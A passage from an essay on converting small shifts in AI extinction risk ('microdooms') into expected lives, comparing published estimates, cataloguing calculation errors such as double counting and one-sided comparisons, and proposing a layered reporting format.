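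The commenter called the calculation naive and thought the true value was probably much lower, because most research has little influence, someone else might have done the same work later, and its effects may fade. These are good reasons to reduce the probability shift. But even if they reduced it by a factor of a million, each second of research would still be worth 10^16 lives, because the shift would be multiplied by the same number of lives.

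Two estimates from 2026 use much smaller stakes. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, estimates that about 90 billion people are at stake. With 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% extinction risk in each generation, there would be about 165 billion future people. Hazem halves this because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent, then adds the people alive now. A microdoom is then an expected loss of 90,000 lives, which is between the first two rows of the full table.

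Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, estimated that a new graduate in AI safety would do as much good as $13.6 million given to the best global health charities. At $4,000 per life, that is 3,400 lives, which implies a shift of only about 0.04 microdooms. The diminishing-returns model from 2023 gives a figure over a thousand times as large.

Part of the difference comes from a mistake in the probability of AI catastrophe. Hazem used 0.75% and attributed it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but in May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. Hazem added a correction, left the rest of the article unchanged, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The result is proportional to this probability, so using 25% would make the result 33 times larger, or about 1.3 microdooms and 110,000 lives.

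The other 2026 estimate is a rough forum calculation in life-years. In its cautious version, people alive today have 332 billion years left, an average of 40 each, and extinction comes in 30 years. Subtracting 30 from 40 leaves a quarter of the total, or 83 billion. This is too low, because using the average ignores how much more children would lose. The middle version includes longer lives and some future births, and comes to about 500 billion. The author also tried an upper estimate in which people live until the heat death of the universe, but abandoned it because the result was too large for a calculator.

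| Estimate | Shift per person, in microdooms | Stakes multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, 2023 | 10 | 8 × 10^9 lives | 80,000 lives |
| Diminishing returns, 2023 | 49 | 8 × 10^9 lives | 390,000 lives |
| Median researcher, 2023 | 31 | 8 × 10^9 lives | 250,000 lives |
| Median researcher, Milky Way figure | 31 | 10^36 lives | 3 × 10^31 lives |
| Hazem, before the correction | 0.04 | 9 × 10^10 lives | 3,400 lives |
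| Cautious calculation, 2026 | 0.01 | 8.3 × 10^10 life-years | 830 life-years |
| Middle calculation, 2026 | 10 | 5 × 10^11 life-years | 5 million life-years |

Outside the Milky Way row, these estimates differ much more in their shifts than in their stakes. The two 2026 calculations in life-years, for example, differ sixfold in their stakes and a thousandfold in their shifts. The stakes make the larger difference only when an estimate uses a cosmic figure for them, as in the Milky Way row.

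The estimates all assume that safety researchers lower the risk. Commenters on Hazem's post doubted this, and one argued that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, replied to Hazem that anyone who works on AI will have an effect that outweighs everything else they do, and that the hard part is making that effect positive. A project might, if it has any effect, have a 70% chance of lowering the risk and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit would then be 40% of what it would be if any effect were certain to lower the risk.

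### Errors and how to spot them

A writer can easily count people who would never be born as "deaths". Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considered a one-in-a-million chance that OpenAI's GPT-5, then unreleased, would kill everyone, and calculated that it would kill 8,000 people on average. He then replaced the world population with Bostrom's 10^16 future people and got an "expected death toll" of ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive. Dividing the expected deaths by the probability of extinction exposes this error. If the result is well above the 8.3 billion people alive, the figure includes people who would never have been born. Greaves and MacAskill more carefully describe a reduction in risk as "equivalent in value" to saving lives, but a reader can easily drop that qualification when repeating the number.

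Another error is to count future people on only one side. *What if the actions that benefits billions of people alive today*, a forum comment about slowing down AI, complains that debates often set the benefits to people alive now against the harms to future people. A full account needs four entries. Suppose the researcher adds one microdoom, saves 10,000 people through better medicine, and also removes half a microdoom from a later danger. With 10^14 future lives at stake, the entries are:

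| | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8,300 deaths | 10,000 lives saved |
| Future people | 10^8 lives prevented | 5 × 10^7 lives made possible |

With all four entries filled in, people alive now gain slightly (10,000 lives gained against 8,300 lost), and future people lose twice as much as they gain (10^8 lives against 5 × 10^7). A critic who compares only the future loss with the present gain will find the harm ten thousand times greater than the benefit, while a supporter who compares only the present loss with the future gain will find the benefit about six thousand times greater than the harm.

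A large imbalance doesn't prove this error. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* describes an argument in which slower medical progress counts for almost nothing beside the loss of all future generations. That comparison can be fair on the total view if it also includes AI's future benefits. Bostrom avoids the problem in his paper on timing by counting only existing people for both risks and benefits. Hazem's comparison is less consistent, because it counts future generations when valuing AI safety but only the life saved when valuing a charity. Thorstad calls it a strong concession to leave out the long-term benefits of global health work.

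Two other errors concern later risk. A microdoom can mean a change in the risk this century, as it does for the researcher, or a change in the risk that humanity ever dies out early. Suppose humanity, if it survives this century, has an even chance of dying out soon afterwards and otherwise goes on to have 10^14 lives. The expected number of future lives if it survives this century is 5 × 10^13. Adding one microdoom this century raises the all-time risk by only half a microdoom, because half the time humanity would have died out anyway.

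| Probability shift | Future it multiplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| This century, 1 microdoom | Expected, 5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^7, correct |
| All time, 0.5 microdooms | Full, 10^14 | 5 × 10^7, correct |
| This century, 1 microdoom | Full, 10^14 | 10^8, too high |
| All time, 0.5 microdooms | Expected, 5 × 10^13 | 2.5 × 10^7, too low |

The third row ignores later risk and the last counts it twice. An estimate probably ignores later risk if it pairs a risk "this century" with a million-year future, without mention of any other danger. For example, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on preventing pandemics this century would add 0.02 future lives on their restricted figure of 10^14. That is right if 10^14 already allows for later dangers. If it doesn't, a 1% risk in each later century would reduce the gain to 0.0002 lives. A forum commenter objected to Thorstad calling such omissions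 mistakes, because they are factual assumptions that the writers had left unstated. The objection is fair, and stating the assumption next to the number would solve the problem.

An estimate double counts when it applies two discounts for the same reason. Hazem's 50% discount for impermanence makes sense if the probability covers every kind of AI catastrophe. But the calculator also lets users choose 0.38%, a forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100. Extinction is permanent, so anyone who uses that forecast should remove the 50% discount.

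Choosing the multiplier after seeing the answer is harder to detect, because every row in the full table has serious defenders. By choosing among the rows, someone can make a microdoom equal 8,300 deaths or 10^18 lives. One sign is a multiplier that changes with the conclusion, as when a developer includes space settlement in the benefits of AI but counts only present deaths among its dangers. But a change isn't proof of bad faith. Bostrom's paper on timing leaves out the future people he had stressed in 2003, and its subtitle says so. The best protection is to write down the multiplier before estimating the shift, and then to show what the neighbouring multipliers would give.

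### A reporting format

A report on the researcher's work could say:

> This estimate is for deciding whether to take the job. Taking it would raise the chance of human extinction this century by about one in a million, after allowing for whoever would otherwise do the work. That means about 8,000 expected deaths among people alive now. If preventing future lives counts as a loss, the expected loss also includes about a million future lives, assuming ten billion lives per century on Earth and a 1% extinction risk in each later century. The number of future lives lost rises to about 100 million if humanity would otherwise last a million years, and to about 10^18 if the estimate includes a chance of space settlement and digital minds and assumes that an AI successor's future would be worth nothing.

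The present deaths come first because almost everyone accepts that they matter. Rounding 8,300 to 8,000 is reasonable because the shift is far less certain than the population. The purpose belongs at the top because an estimate made for choosing a career may not be useful for justifying the risk to others, assigning blame or setting compensation. Someone setting compensation, for example, might need only the figure for present deaths, converted into money.

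The first figure should also come with a note on whether it includes disasters short of extinction. One forum commenter argued that a one-in-10,000 chance of GPT-5 killing everyone would mean far more than 800,000 expected deaths, because smaller disasters are more likely than larger ones. Using a distribution based on war deaths, the commenter got 67.6 million. The general point is sound, but the 67.6 million figure is not, because the calculation treats it as certain that the release would kill at least 25 million people.

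Separate lines are useful because the best choice can depend on the multiplier. Greaves and MacAskill report their results this way and invite readers to substitute their own estimates. The table gives their estimates of how many future lives $100 could add through three kinds of work on extinction risk. For comparison, they estimate that $100 spent on malaria nets saves about 0.025 lives in the near future.

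| Use of $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^14 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10^12 | 10^6 | 100 |
| Pandemic prevention | 2 × 10^8 | 200 | 0.02 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

AI safety beats malaria nets in every column. Asteroid detection beats them in the first two but does about 800 times worse in the last. If someone gave 10% credence to the first column and 90% to the last, the average for asteroid detection would be 30,000 lives, with no sign that the result depended entirely on the less likely column.

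### Objections to reporting separate figures

A decision-maker may need a single ranking, and a report with four separate figures leaves the hardest step to the reader. Bentham's Bulldog would combine the figures by credence. He supposes a 1% chance that the future could hold 10^30 people, then reduces the value a hundredfold for each of two corrections for risk and population, which still leaves 10^24 expected lives. Someone who reasons this way may think that listing the smaller figures separately leaves the calculation unfinished.

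The average adds very little information because the largest figure largely determines it. Readers can't recover the separate figures from the average, but they can quickly calculate the average if they have those figures and the researcher's credences.

Separate figures also make it easier to see when an argument has changed. One commenter pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog's reply to Thorstad relies on two claims beyond the claim that many people will live if we avoid extinction: that powerful technology could almost eliminate every other risk, and that there is at least a small chance of a vast population afterwards. Those two claims would have to appear beside the largest figure, where a reader could reject them without rejecting the whole estimate.

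Putting present deaths first could still make them seem more important than they are. Someone who accepts the total view may object that these deaths are only a small part of the loss. The objection is partly right, since a person who remembers only one figure will probably remember the first. Häggström gives a practical reason for putting present deaths first anyway. He thinks there are good arguments for longtermism, but calls future lives an impractical detour when arguing for action on AI, because the same catastrophe would kill all of us and our families.

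The figures for the researcher, which run from 8,000 to 10^18 lives, measure different things, so they are not a range of uncertainty with the truth somewhere in the middle. The geometric mean of the lowest and highest figures (the square root of their product) is about 90 billion lives, but none of the views in the full table implies that number. Greaves and MacAskill use this kind of average for two estimates of pandemic risk, which makes sense because both are estimates of the same thing.

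Even separate figures can look more reliable than they are. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people should adjust estimates built from guesses towards a sceptical starting point, and that most such adjustments are much too small. In his experience, the more closely GiveWell examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found. Reporting the figures separately makes the guesses visible but doesn't correct for that optimism. The biggest guess in the researcher's report is the one-in-a-million shift.

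Some comparisons don't need the format. A funder choosing between two safety projects can compare microdooms directly, without deciding whether the future will hold 10^20 or 10^40 people. This works only if both projects affect extinction risk over the same period and have few other important effects. To compare either project with malaria nets, the funder still has to choose a multiplier.
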